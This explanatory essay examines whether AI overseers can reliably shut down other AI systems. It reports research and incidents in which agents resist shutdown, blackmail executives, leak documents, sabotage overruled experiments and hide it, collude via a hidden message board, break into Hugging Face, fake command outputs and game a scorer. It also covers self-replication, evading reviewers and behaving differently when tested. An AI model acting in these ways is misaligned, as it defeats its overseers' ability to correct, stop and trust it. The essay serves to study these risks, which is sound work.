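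Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, instead propose agents whose final goal is their own shutdown. An overseer AI wouldn't have to overpower such a target, because the target would want to be shut down. The goal would also act as a tripwire, because an agent that became capable enough to escape human control would use its new abilities to shut itself down.

People can get work out of such an agent only by keeping the shutdown button out of its reach and offering shutdown as a reward for finishing a task. The main objection is that an agent that wants to be shut down but can't do it directly may manipulate people into doing it, perhaps by doing something alarming (see the bottom row of the table above). Goldstein and Robinson think this problem is less serious than Soares and colleagues suggest.

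A target whose goal is to stay off might still object to a reset, because restarting it from an earlier state works against that goal. It could resist an overseer that planned to fix it and put it back to work. It would prefer to be terminated, the opposite of what most arguments about survival would predict.

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) develops the tripwire in more detail. It describes an AI inside two nested sandboxes, with a simple, reliable shutdown button between them. The outer sandbox is as secure as possible. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that an AI with any worrying ability could get out of it. The AI's primary goal is to shut itself down quickly and without disturbing anything else. If it can't, its secondary goal is to help people with their work.

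Suppose the developers worry that the AI might gain unrestricted access to the web. They could set up a public website that shuts the AI down when it visits, and tell the AI the address. The AI would then use its new access to switch itself off. The developers would need a similar exit for every other dangerous ability. For example, if they feared that the AI might manipulate people, they could let it shut itself down by solving puzzles about what people think and feel, and make these puzzles easier than manipulating anyone.

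Conitzer doesn't claim that this would be foolproof. He sketches an argument that nobody would ever create a dangerous AI this way, and it needs four assumptions:

- Every dangerous set of abilities is preceded by a weaker set that is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
- Developers test an AI between those two levels before they try anything stronger.
- That AI does escape and press the button immediately.
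- People then stop building stronger AI.

The last assumption may be the hardest to believe, because a company whose expensive new model keeps switching itself off would be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox and try again until the sandbox no longer gave any warning. Conitzer also worries that people could come to depend on an AI that works well for years and then finds a way to shut itself down.

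Conitzer's most unusual concern is that an AI designed to want shutdown, so that it is easy to stop, might interfere with other AIs without authorization. It may reason that similar AIs elsewhere probably think as it does, so if it helps them shut down, that is evidence that they would do the same for it. Under some theories of rational choice, it should therefore help them, even though it cares only about its own shutdown. Conitzer suggests that a more careful goal, such as shutting down without outside help, might prevent this.

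### What a learning agent infers from interruptions

An agent can learn to avoid its off switch without understanding it. Reinforcement learning trains an agent on the rewards its actions bring, and an interruption can change those rewards. Suppose an agent earns 10 points for a one-hour session on foreign invoices and 6 for one on domestic invoices. An overseer AI stops half of the foreign sessions, and a stopped session earns nothing. Foreign sessions now average 5 points, so the agent learns to work on domestic invoices. It has learned to avoid the work that the overseer interrupts, although nobody intended to teach it that.

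Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong addressed this in 2016 with safe interruptibility, which aims for the agent to learn the same behaviour it would have learned without interruptions. Gunter and colleagues explain that this mainly requires treating an override as if the agent had chosen the action itself, instead of as something its surroundings did to it. An agent trained this way would still value the foreign invoices at 10 points an hour and would not try to dodge the overseer.

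The drawback is that the agent also learns nothing useful from being stopped. If the overseer stepped in because the agent was paying foreign invoices twice, the agent will do it again unless someone corrects the fault separately. Carey and Everitt also classify safe interruptibility as a variant of utility indifference, which gives an agent no reason to avoid building incorrigible subagents or to maintain equipment needed only for shutdown.

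When there are several agents, each can also learn from interruptions to the others. If an overseer AI keeps pausing a payment agent, an invoice agent that relies on it may learn to route work elsewhere, even if nobody has ever interrupted the invoice agent. In 2017, El Mhamdi and colleagues extended safe interruptibility to such groups and found conditions under which it holds for agents that observe one another's actions. Agents that learn independently need something more, such as a way to detect interruptions and discard the affected experience.

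### From training to a new situation

All these designs assume that the target still has the intended goals when it receives the order. Thorstad discusses a model by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár that gives a reason to doubt this. They assume that a trained agent is equally likely to have learned any set of rewards that fits its behaviour in training. In an unfamiliar situation with many options besides shutdown, this assumption can again support the counting argument that a random goal will probably favour staying on.

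Thorstad finds the assumption implausible. It implies that an agent trained not to steal goats or garden snakes has learned nothing about whether to steal an albino snake. Modern systems generalise better than that, though imperfectly. An agent that has accepted many kinds of shutdown order will probably accept a slightly different one. That is less likely if its training included few such orders, or if they all came from people and the new one comes from another AI.

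Gunter and colleagues offer a partial guarantee for language models by proving a limit on how quickly a model's probability of shutting down can fall as its inputs drift away from those it has already handled safely. The limit is useful when the new inputs closely resemble the old ones, so it may not help much with an agent that has just gained new tools or access. Developers also have to decide what counts as shutting down. Gunter and colleagues suggest counting an agent as safely shut down only if it has created no remote subagents, but admit that this may be hard to measure.

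## Does greater capability make shutdown reliable?

If the target AI refuses an order to stop, the overseer AI has to overcome its resistance. A much more capable overseer would probably win most of these contests, but winning all of them is far harder, and the chance of doing so falls as the number of contests grows. LeCun expected a specialised defender to win every time, and many people expect the same of a more capable one.

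### Winning usually and winning every time

Chess players measure strength with a rating system devised by the physicist Arpad Elo. A player whose rating is *D* points higher than the opponent's has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. If a target either gets away or doesn't, there are no draws, and the expected score is the chance of winning. A 400-point lead gives a 10/11 chance, or about 91%, and an 800-point lead gives 100/101, or about 99%. In chess, 800 points roughly separate a world champion from a strong club player.

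Nobody has Elo ratings for shutting down AI systems, but the formula shows what a long run of victories would take:

| Overseer's lead | Wins one contest | Wins 50 independent contests in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 200 points | 76% | About one in a million |
| 400 points | 91% | 0.9% |
| 800 points | 99% | 61% |
| 1,200 points | 99.9% | 95% |

When an overseer's lead is already large, every extra 400 points makes a loss about ten times rarer. An overseer that faces ten times as many contests therefore needs another 400 points to keep the same chance of losing none of them.

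Fifty contests is a plausible number. One target could try to escape 50 times, or a large company could have 50 agents misbehave in a year.

The last column assumes that contests are independent, but real ones may not be. Suppose there is a 9% chance that the target knows a trick that always works against this overseer, and that otherwise the overseer always wins. The overseer still has a 91% chance of winning any one contest, but it now has a 91% chance of winning all 50 and a 9% chance of losing all 50.

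### A weak Go player that beats a superhuman one

Researchers have found a trick of this kind in the board game Go, which the program KataGo plays far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program solely to beat KataGo. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman strength.

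The adversary won by tricking KataGo into serious blunders, not by playing Go well. Typically, it got KataGo to build a large ring of stones that KataGo wrongly took to be safe. The adversary plays poorly against other opponents, yet on the Elo formula its 97% score against KataGo corresponds to a lead of about 600 points, which would make it by far the best Go player in the world. A rating can't reflect both results because it gives each player a single number.

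The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts can learn it and use it unaided. Wang and colleagues found that the weakness persisted in versions of KataGo trained to resist the attack.

In 2024, Tom Tseng, who had worked on the attack, and other researchers tested three defences for KataGo: training it on hand-made positions that exposed the weakness, running repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and using a different type of neural network. Some stopped known attacks, but none held up against a newly trained adversary. Most of the reliable attacks were new versions of the old one. Go ought to be fairly easy to defend, since the rules never change and KataGo is already superhuman on average.

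This result supports part of LeCun's case, because a narrow program beat a far better all-round player. It doesn't show that the narrow program would win "every time". At a 97% win rate, it would have about a 22% chance of winning 50 independent games in a row.

The same result should worry anyone who relies on a highly capable overseer, because a less capable target might find a blind spot and get past it. Whether the overseer or the target is more capable in general, that alone doesn't determine which will win a particular contest.

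The outcome may depend largely on which side can practise against the other. The adversary learned to beat KataGo by training against it. If an overseer's operators hold the target's weights, they can rehearse a shutdown against a private copy as often as they like, while the target may get only one attempt at the real overseer. The target could also practise if the overseer ran on a model that anyone can download. Since the Go attack carried over to other programs, practising on a similar model might be enough.

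None of this requires the target to care about survival, since the adversary was only trying to win at Go.

### When the target can copy itself

In the contests described so far, the overseer only has to stop one running system. If the target can copy itself, the overseer has to remove copies faster than new ones appear. The target might copy itself to survive, but it might also do so to finish its work sooner.

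Suppose each copy makes another at an average rate of *b* per day, and the overseer removes each copy at an average rate of *d* per day. Mathematicians call this a birth–death process. Let *q* be the probability that the overseer eventually eliminates a single copy and all its descendants. Either the overseer removes that copy before it multiplies, which has a probability of *d*/(*b* + *d*), or the copy makes another first, which has a probability of *b*/(*b* + *d*). In the second case, there are two copies, and the overseer has to eliminate both lines of descent. This gives

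*q* = *d*/(*b* + *d*) + *q*² × *b*/(*b* + *d*)

The equation has two solutions, *q* = 1 and *q* = *d*/*b*. If *d* is at least as large as *b*, elimination is eventually certain. If *d* is smaller, the probability of elimination is *d*/*b* for one copy and (*d*/*b*)ⁿ for *n* copies, because the overseer has to eliminate every line separately.

An overseer that removes copies at nine-tenths of the rate at which they multiply has a 90% chance of eliminating a target with one copy. The chance falls to 35% with ten copies and 0.5% with fifty. Starting early can therefore matter more than speed. An overseer half as fast as its target has a 50% chance against a single copy, which is higher than the faster overseer's chance against ten.

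Eliminating every copy may also take a long time, even when the overseer is certain to succeed eventually. If there are fifty copies at the start, each replicates once a day on average, and the overseer removes copies at the same rate, it will eventually eliminate them all. But after 99 days, there is still about a 40% chance that at least one copy is running.

The model makes several assumptions that could be wrong:

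- **The rates stay constant.** In practice, the overseer may learn how the target spreads, or the target may learn how to hide.
- **There is always room for another copy.** Large models need expensive hardware, so copies may run out of suitable computers.
- **The overseer can deal with any number of copies at once.** If it can remove only 20 a day in total and each copy makes another every day, it falls behind once there are more than 20, however easily it wins each contest.
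- **The copies survive or fail independently.** If all fifty need the same password, cancelling it could stop them all in a minute.

The last two points support opposite conclusions, and which one matters more depends on how the target AI is run. Copies of an agent that all call one company's API are easy to stop together. Copies that each have their own copy of the weights and run on computers with different owners are much closer to what the model describes.

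The UK AI Security Institute has measured how close AI systems are to copying themselves without help. In 2025 it tested five leading models on RepliBench, a set of tasks that test the separate skills this requires, such as obtaining computing power. On 15 of the 20 kinds of task, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The institute concluded that these models were not yet a credible threat but were improving quickly. At the end of 2025, it reported success rates of about 60% on its self-replication tests, up from about 5% in 2023. Success at separate tasks in a test environment does not show that a model could spread across the internet while people try to stop it. But the models tested are now about a year old or more, so the results probably understate what current ones can do.

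### What theory rules out

Two theoretical results seem to show that some targets are beyond any overseer's control. The first is the law of requisite variety, from the 1950s, by W. Ross Ashby, who helped found cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. It holds that a controller needs enough different responses to match the different disturbances it faces.

For example, if a target has 12 possible moves and each needs a different response, an overseer with only three responses can't narrow the results to fewer than four. It needs 12 responses to get the same result every time. This seems to favour a capable overseer, since capability usually brings a wider choice of actions.

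But Ashby's law assumes that different moves need different responses. Cutting the power stops a target in a sealed room whether it is writing an email, planning a theft or playing chess, so a guard with a switch needs only one response. The law becomes a real constraint once the target can make the switch useless, for instance by moving to another building or handing its work to an agent elsewhere. Keeping the target confined may therefore be an easier way to satisfy the law than building a more versatile overseer.

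In 2021, Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues argued that no program can determine, for every possible program and input, whether running the program on that input will harm people. Their proof builds on Alan Turing's work on the halting problem, which showed that no general procedure can tell whether any given program will eventually finish or run forever.

A program could run a long calculation and then do something harmful if the calculation ever finishes. To know whether this program is harmful, an overseer must know whether the calculation finishes. A perfect detector of harm would therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing proved no program can do. Greater capability doesn't help, because the proof applies to all programs.

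The result applies only to a detector that must be right about every possible program, while an overseer needs to judge only the programs it encounters. Many programs are simple enough to check, and developers can choose to build systems that are easier to analyse. An overseer can also stop any program it can't show to be safe. If its checks are sound, it will never let a harmful program run, but it will stop many harmless ones.

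More importantly, the proof only limits how well an overseer can know when to stop a program. The overseer could still shut down every agent after an hour without predicting what any of them would have done next. That rule would need almost no intelligence, but it would also interrupt useful work.

### Stopping many systems at once

An order to stop may have to cover many systems that depend on one another. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) organises research by the number of people and AI systems involved, and treats controlling several systems as a separate subject from controlling one. It also pairs shutdown with "handoff", passing a system's work to someone or something else.

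Shutting down every system gets harder as the number of systems grows. If each of 100 systems has a 99% chance of obeying a stop order, and the failures are independent, the chance that all 100 stop is about 37%.

Shutdown can also fail because of how the systems are connected. Companies often set up programs to restart each other after a crash. Suppose two agents check on each other every ten seconds, and the overseer needs thirty seconds to stop one. While the overseer is stopping the second agent, the second restarts the first. The overseer could fail indefinitely even though neither agent is trying to stay on. It needs to stop both within ten seconds or turn off the restart feature first.

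The order in which an overseer stops systems can matter too. If it stops a shop's stock agent before its sales agent, the sales agent may keep selling goods that the shop doesn't have. If it stops everything at once, nothing is left to deal with the orders customers have already placed. A more capable overseer could help by working out which systems depend on which and who should take over, but people could do much of this planning before anything goes wrong.

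Critch and Krueger warn that a safety technique that works on present systems may fail on more powerful ones and give people a false sense of security. They also argue that AI could threaten humanity's survival without reaching human-level or fully general intelligence.

### Options against an AI that has already spread

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American research organisation, assumes that a rogue AI has spread around the world and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat. He examines three responses that somebody could, in principle, carry out alone and at short notice: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse that damages electronics, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools to fight the rogue system.

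According to Deep News' summary of the study, *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), none of the three is a reliable solution. Each is highly uncertain, would cause severe collateral damage and would be very hard to carry out.

The copying model helps to explain why. A pulse removes many copies at once, but it misses copies outside its range and destroys equipment that people need, possibly including the overseer's own computers. Shutting down the internet stops the target from spreading, but it also stops the overseer from reaching the copies that already exist, so *b* and *d* both fall.

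AI tools that hunt the target look like the best of the three options in theory, because they would raise *d* with less destruction. But such a tool has to get into every computer that holds a copy of the target, and most of the owners will never have heard of the tool. To keep up with the target, it may have to run on thousands of machines itself. Two AI systems would then be spreading across the world's computers, and people would be relying on the second to have the right goal.

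A response must also target the right system. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American security officials during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying who or what was behind the attack emerged as a key need.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, people had to stop a group of agents that had broken out of a test. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and had turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents were supposed to work separately in isolated environments, but they found a way to leave messages for one another, reached the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face. An unreleased research model did most of this, although GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved.

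METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, examined the agents' records. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July and that 700 joined the attack. Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) reports that the records missed some of the activity and that the investigators used AI agents to help read the rest.

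The agents were trying to pass the test, which doesn't require a wish to survive. Greenblatt says they most often joined the attack to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Some "sacrificial" agents ended their own runs to gather information for the others. Stopping one of these agents would have done little to stop the group, because others could continue with what it had learned.

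OpenAI's technical report gives most of the dates below:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert about the test agents. Staff investigate and decide that the run can continue. |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal service, takes it offline and cancels their credentials. |
| 7–8 July | The tests resume. A day later, agents have a new message board. |
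| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing which model is responsible. |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate, and it begins to stop the tests. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and blocks the test from running at all. |
| 23 July | OpenAI's staff report that they have shut down everything running on the research model's family. |
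| 29 July | OpenAI finds one more version of the model and shuts it down. |

OpenAI began stopping the tests within about a day of the alert on 19 July, but took ten days to find and stop the last version. Counting from the earlier alert on 27 June, the shutdown took 32 days.

The tests ran on computers that OpenAI controlled, and its staff could stop them once they decided to, so the delay had little to do with the agents' strength. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Alfonseca and colleagues' proof that no detector can recognise every harmful program does not explain why the run continued on 27 June, when a detector had raised the alarm and people decided not to stop it.

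The repair on 5 July also shows how a reset can fail. It wiped the old message board, but the people in charge of the response had not understood what the board was for. The tests restarted with agents that had the same tendencies, and these agents built a new board. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control of the internal service. OpenAI later shut the research model down by moving its weights into restricted storage, but did not delete them.

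Hugging Face took longer to notice the attack than to analyse it. The attackers spent about two and a half days inside its systems, and Hugging Face recovered a record of about 17,600 of their actions. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to a language model that separates security warnings from everyday noise. The break-in spread over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day.

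After the attack was detected, the company used AI agents to go through the attackers' log. In hours rather than the usual days, the agents traced which passwords the attackers had touched and separated real damage from decoys. The company used more conventional measures against the intruders, closing the security flaws, rebuilding the affected machines and replacing the stolen credentials.

At first, Hugging Face tried to analyse the log with leading commercial models. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests, because they could not tell somebody investigating an attack from somebody carrying one out. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could download and run on its own computers. The commercial models may well have been more capable, but GLM-5.2 was available for the job. (A model's own refusal to act against another AI is a separate matter.)

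An AI overseer might have caught the agents much earlier. OpenAI offers customers a second model that reviews an agent's riskier actions before they go ahead, but it did not use this reviewer in the tests. When OpenAI later ran the reviewer on a sample of records from the incident, the reviewer flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. These experiments were preliminary, and OpenAI sells the product and already knew what had gone wrong.

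An agent that needs ten dangerous steps to break out has to get all ten past the reviewer. If the reviewer catches 60% of such steps and its misses are independent, all ten get through only about once in 10,000 attempts. But the misses may not be independent, since a trick that hides one step might hide them all. Greenblatt reports that agents faked the output of a command in more than 7% of the transcripts. The fakes he saw were obvious tests, and OpenAI found that these attempts did not affect the logs its monitors read.

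OpenAI could end the incident because it held the weights and ran the computers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) warns that many other models, including open ones, will soon have similar abilities. No single company could stop every copy of an open model.

Such incidents may also be more common than is publicly known. California is suing OpenAI over the attack. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese newspaper report based on NBC News, says the state alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during tests more than 80 times, but had made only 27 cases public. If the allegation is true, an overseer with a 99% chance of containing each incident would have had about a 45% chance of containing all 80.

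## Do current models resist being shut down?

Since 2025, researchers have tested whether language models resist being shut down by giving them a task and announcing a shutdown partway through. Some models interfered with the shutdown in most runs, but small changes to their instructions could bring that rate close to zero. Most of these tests used models that companies have since replaced.

### Maths problems and a shutdown warning

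Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, ran the best-known experiments. A model worked through a short list of easy maths problems, requesting them one at a time. Partway through, a message warned that the next request would shut down the machine it was running on. If the model allowed the shutdown, it couldn't finish the list. Palisade counted a run as resistance if the model interfered with the shutdown.

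In early results from July 2025, OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When Palisade then told the models to allow the shutdown, three OpenAI models still interfered in some runs, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro never did. Grok 3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 never interfered, with or without the instruction.

Palisade later tested thirteen models. According to Thorstad, the three most capable (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs when they had no instruction to allow it. Adding that instruction cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When Palisade added that this applied even if the task was unfinished, Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time. Its rate fell to 2% only when Palisade told it that shutdown took priority over everything else. Grok 3 had never interfered, so a model's good record may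 be weak evidence of how its successor will behave.

Even a 2% rate of interference is high for an overseer that has to shut down many agents. If that rate carried over to real agents and each interfered independently, the chance that at least one in 100 would interfere is about 87%.

Thorstad reads most of the results for the other twelve models as evidence against widespread resistance. He also points out that Palisade studied only one task, in which continuing did no real harm. Still, o3 and GPT-5 allowed shutdown only after someone told them to, and a company can easily forget to give its invoice agent that instruction.

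Palisade also found that the instruction worked less well in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, than in the user's message. OpenAI had trained its models to give the system prompt priority over user messages, and developers would normally put such a rule there.

An independent replication supports the basic finding. In a one-week project published by BlueDot, which trains people in AI safety, a participant ran Palisade's code on o4-mini with a system prompt that included an instruction to allow shutdown. The model resisted in about 15% of 100 runs, compared with 23.4% of Palisade's 1,000 runs. The margins of error just overlap, and the participant did not find the difference surprising in such a small sample.

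### Agents that learn of their replacement

In June 2025, Anthropic published tests of how 16 models from several companies behaved as agents when facing replacement by another model. *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (Salib, 2025) describes the results. Each model worked as an email agent at a fictional company, usually with a harmless goal such as promoting American industry. In one scenario, the emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the agent. Five leading models from different companies tried to blackmail him in 79% to 96% of runs.

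In a more extreme scenario, the executive was trapped in a room that was running out of oxygen, and the agent could cancel the emergency alert. On average, the models cancelled it about 60% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 94% of runs, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet never did.

The threat of replacement clearly mattered, because no model attempted blackmail in the control runs without it. But Anthropic designed the scenarios to leave the agent few options besides blackmail. In some versions, the emails said that colleagues had already tried and failed to change the executive's mind. Salib expects that many models would otherwise have tried persuasion first. The 96% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often an office agent would blackmail its manager.

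Anthropic also tested models that were told their successor would have the same goals. An agent that cared only about its assigned goal should have accepted being replaced, yet the models still misbehaved at high rates. In one run, Claude Opus 4 reasoned that it couldn't verify that its successor would share its goals. Even an agent with no wish to survive could coherently resist for that reason, although a model's written reasoning may not reflect what caused its behaviour.

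In another scenario, the agent faced no threat of shutdown, but its company had changed direction in a way that conflicted with its goal. All 16 models leaked confidential documents to a competitor, in 4% to 100% of runs depending on the model. The goal conflict alone was enough to cause serious misconduct.

### Four explanations

A model that interferes with its shutdown might have a drive to survive. It might be determined to finish its task, or confused about which of two instructions comes first. Or it might be playing a role, because the prompt reads like the start of a story about an AI fighting for its life and the model continues the story. In their simplest forms, these explanations predict different results:

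| Explanation | Model knows that shutdown comes first | Shutdown comes after the task is done | Model learns it will be wiped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to survive | Still resists | Resists | Resists more |
| Determination to finish | May still resist | Complies | No change |
| Confused priorities | Complies | Complies | No change |
| Role-play | Depends on the story | Depends on the story | Resists more if the story calls for it |

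More than one explanation could be true of the same model. A model with a weak drive to survive that clear instructions can override would also behave much like a confused one.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried all three conditions in its own version of Palisade's test. Its paper, *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, reports 1,000 runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro in each condition. The team counted a run as compliant only if the model went straight ahead with the request that would shut it down, so even looking around first was a failure.

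Without instructions about shutdown, Gemini allowed it in only 7% of runs. Telling the model in advance to allow shutdown raised this to 84%. In some of the failed runs, it had done nothing, treating inaction as the way to accept shutdown, so the team told it to keep making requests. They also made clear that shutdown took priority over the maths. With both changes, compliance rose to 100%, and it stayed there when the team added that Gemini's operators would wipe it and replace it with a newer model.

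Gemini also complied every time the shutdown came after it had submitted its answers. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did the same in 500 runs each, and the clarified instructions removed their resistance too. BlueDot's participant tried similar wording on o4-mini in Palisade's original setup and saw no resistance in 100 runs.

These results count heavily against a strong drive to survive in these models. Google DeepMind acknowledges that they don't rule out a weak one, and zero failures in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%. It also warns that resistance could return in a modified version of the test. Palisade's clarified instructions worked less well than DeepMind's even in DeepMind's setup, so the exact wording matters a good deal.

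One of Palisade's results seems to support the idea that models resist shutdown in order to survive. All the models it tested resisted more when told that they would never run again after the shutdown. But Palisade thought the models had probably recognised the situation as fictional, so the result would also fit role-play.

A reader of Palisade's early results suggested that the models were acting as if an automatic grader would score their answers, as happens in much of a reasoning model's training. The reader rewrote the instructions so that a model earned points for the maths unless it was notified of a shutdown, in which case it then earned points only for allowing the shutdown. In 100 runs each, o3 and o4-mini never resisted. When the instructions included a line like the one about never running again, o4-mini resisted twice and o3 still never did. This is evidence that the models resist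 shutdown to finish the task rather than to survive, although the reader had adjusted the wording by trial and error on two of the models, including o4-mini.

### DeepMind's study of March 2026

In a broader study in March 2026, Google DeepMind researchers traced much of the earlier blackmail and sabotage to prompts that stressed how important it was for the model to achieve its goal (Kahn, 2026, *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*). Without such language, the risk that a model would scheme or sabotage to preserve itself fell to almost nothing. The researchers said companies almost never use such language in practice.

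Anthropic's 2025 tests fit this explanation only partly. Salib notes that Anthropic, unlike the researchers in an earlier experiment, never told the models to put their goal above everything else, and that some versions of the tests gave them no explicit goal. The models still misbehaved at high rates. This may be because a prompt can push a model towards resistance without mentioning its goal, for instance by leaving it no other way to stay running.

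Later that month, a team led by Dawn Song at Berkeley published a study that mainly tested whether models protect one another, but also measured whether they resist their own shutdown. Song told Kahn that her prompts did not stress the importance of the task. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 1% of runs when it was alone, which agrees well with DeepMind's finding. The rate rose to 31% when it knew of another model.

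Taking out the goal language therefore doesn't remove every cause of resistance. In one run, Gemini 3 Flash reasoned that if it shut down, the other model would lose its partner. This could be role-play or something closer to a real preference, and Song says her team doesn't know what causes the behaviour. Anyone planning to have an AI oversee a group of agents has reason, given the jump from 1% to 31%, to test each agent with other agents present as well as alone.

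### Goals that last as long as the task

To resist shutdown in Palisade's test, a model needs only a goal that lasts until it submits its answers, much like Russell's coffee robot. DeepMind's control runs fit LeCun's reply that the robot can be switched off once it has delivered the coffee, because models that had submitted their answers let the shutdown happen.

That is reassuring for short tasks. But an agent that processes a company's invoices never runs out of work to submit, so it may always have the same reason to resist being shut down.

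Readers of DeepMind's 2025 results disagreed about how much this matters. One thought the team had misdescribed its findings. He believed the models did reason that avoiding shutdown would help with the task, but prioritized explicit instructions. He expected longer and more demanding training to strengthen this instrumental reasoning, and doubted that developers could write an instruction against every harmful shortcut.

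A member of the team replied that a model that adopts a goal from its prompt is very different from one that carries its own goal from task to task. If developers can set the goal in each session, they can also tell the model that accepting shutdown takes priority. The critic answered that the danger is much the same if a model concludes anew in every session that staying on would help it reach its goal. They agreed on what the models had done but disagreed, mainly about whether written instructions would still control more capable ones.

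Some evidence suggests that long-term goals make misbehaviour more likely. *SchemeArena* (2026) tested five agents for scheming, in which an agent secretly works towards an aim that conflicts with its task. Adding a long-term goal sharply raised the rate of scheming in all five and had a stronger effect than anything else the researchers varied, though the agents sometimes schemed without one. Because the researchers supplied the goal themselves, the experiment doesn't show whether models already have such goals.

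Avoiding shutdown in a test also doesn't necessarily show that a model has a goal. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) asks a very small model to choose between "keep" and "stop" in imaginary shutdown scenarios. It treats "keep" as a response that looks like self-preservation, but cautions that this choice doesn't demonstrate an objective, motive or intention. The same caution applies to tests in which a model acts instead of choosing an answer, because one action under one prompt can't establish what the model would pursue elsewhere.

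Some agents ended their own runs during the Hugging Face attack. This is some evidence, from outside this kind of test, that their final goal was not their own survival.

### The newest models

Palisade's thirteen-model comparison predates Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, and GPT-6 Astra, released in September, so it can't show how often either would interfere with shutdown. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has attempted blackmail on the company's old blackmail test, whereas Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of runs.

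A perfect score on a well-known test could mean that the developer trained for it. Anthropic found that training on situations very similar to the test could cut the blackmail rate a lot without improving behaviour in a broader audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a rate near zero this way, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models.

Other training methods seem to change models more deeply. In one experiment, training on examples of a model declining to misbehave cut the average rate of misbehavior across three tests only from 22% to 15%. Rewriting the examples so that the model also explained its values cut the rate to 3%. Anthropic got the same improvement with one twenty-eighth as much data by training the model to advise people on their own ethical dilemmas, which hardly resembled the tests. In another experiment, training on documents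 about Claude's principles and stories about admirable AI systems lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

Anthropic now thinks the behaviour came mostly from the model's initial training on large amounts of text, and that later training, which was largely on ordinary chats, did too little to discourage it when the model acts as an agent. This and the effect of the stories lend some support to the role-play explanation. A model that has read about many AI characters may behave better once it has a different idea of which one it is.

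Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that automated monitoring of the company's internal use found attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 of the model's responses. In these attempts, the model was trying to complete the user's task, not pursue an independent goal. The card also reports that a review of about 1.5 million training episodes, done mostly by other Claude models working from summaries, found no clear evidence of unexpected coherent goals.

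The same document suggests that determination to finish a task hasn't gone away. In one simulated session, Claude Opus 5 received a reminder that deleting data required fresh confirmation from the user. It treated an earlier request to tidy up as confirmation and deleted 120 jobs. Anthropic found that Opus 5 ignores explicit constraints about as often as the previous Opus model. An instruction to allow shutdown is also an explicit constraint, so an overseer shouldn't assume the model will always follow that instruction when it interferes with a task.

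In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) report new failures they found by looking for them. They put models in a simulated AI company where the agent had objected to an experiment and been overruled. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. GPT-5.5 interfered in 7 runs and Claude Opus 4.8 in 5, but both told the team every time. The agent was acting on its objection to the research, not trying to save itself. The researchers report the same pattern in other settings, including one where an agent faced shutdown.

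Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these rates, because they adjusted the scenario while testing it on only some of the models. Twenty runs is also a small sample. A model that interferes 10% of the time has about a one in eight chance of not interfering in any of them.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), as revised six days after publication, similarly warns that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings. It advises readers to weigh the results alongside the remaining failures, the limits of its monitoring and signs that the model recognises tests.

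Newer models may also behave well partly because they recognize that they are being tested. Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage in the UK AI Security Institute's tests of AI research assistants. But when the models could reason before answering, an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 17% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36%. In Anthropic's 2025 experiments, models misbehaved less when they suspected that a scenario was fake.

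Suspicion of being tested can make a model look more dangerous than it would be in real use, as well as safer. In 89% of the cases where Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to comply despite DeepMind's advance warning, it had considered whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. One of the researchers compared this to an escape room, where a player told that taking the key will end the game may assume that the real challenge is to take it anyway.

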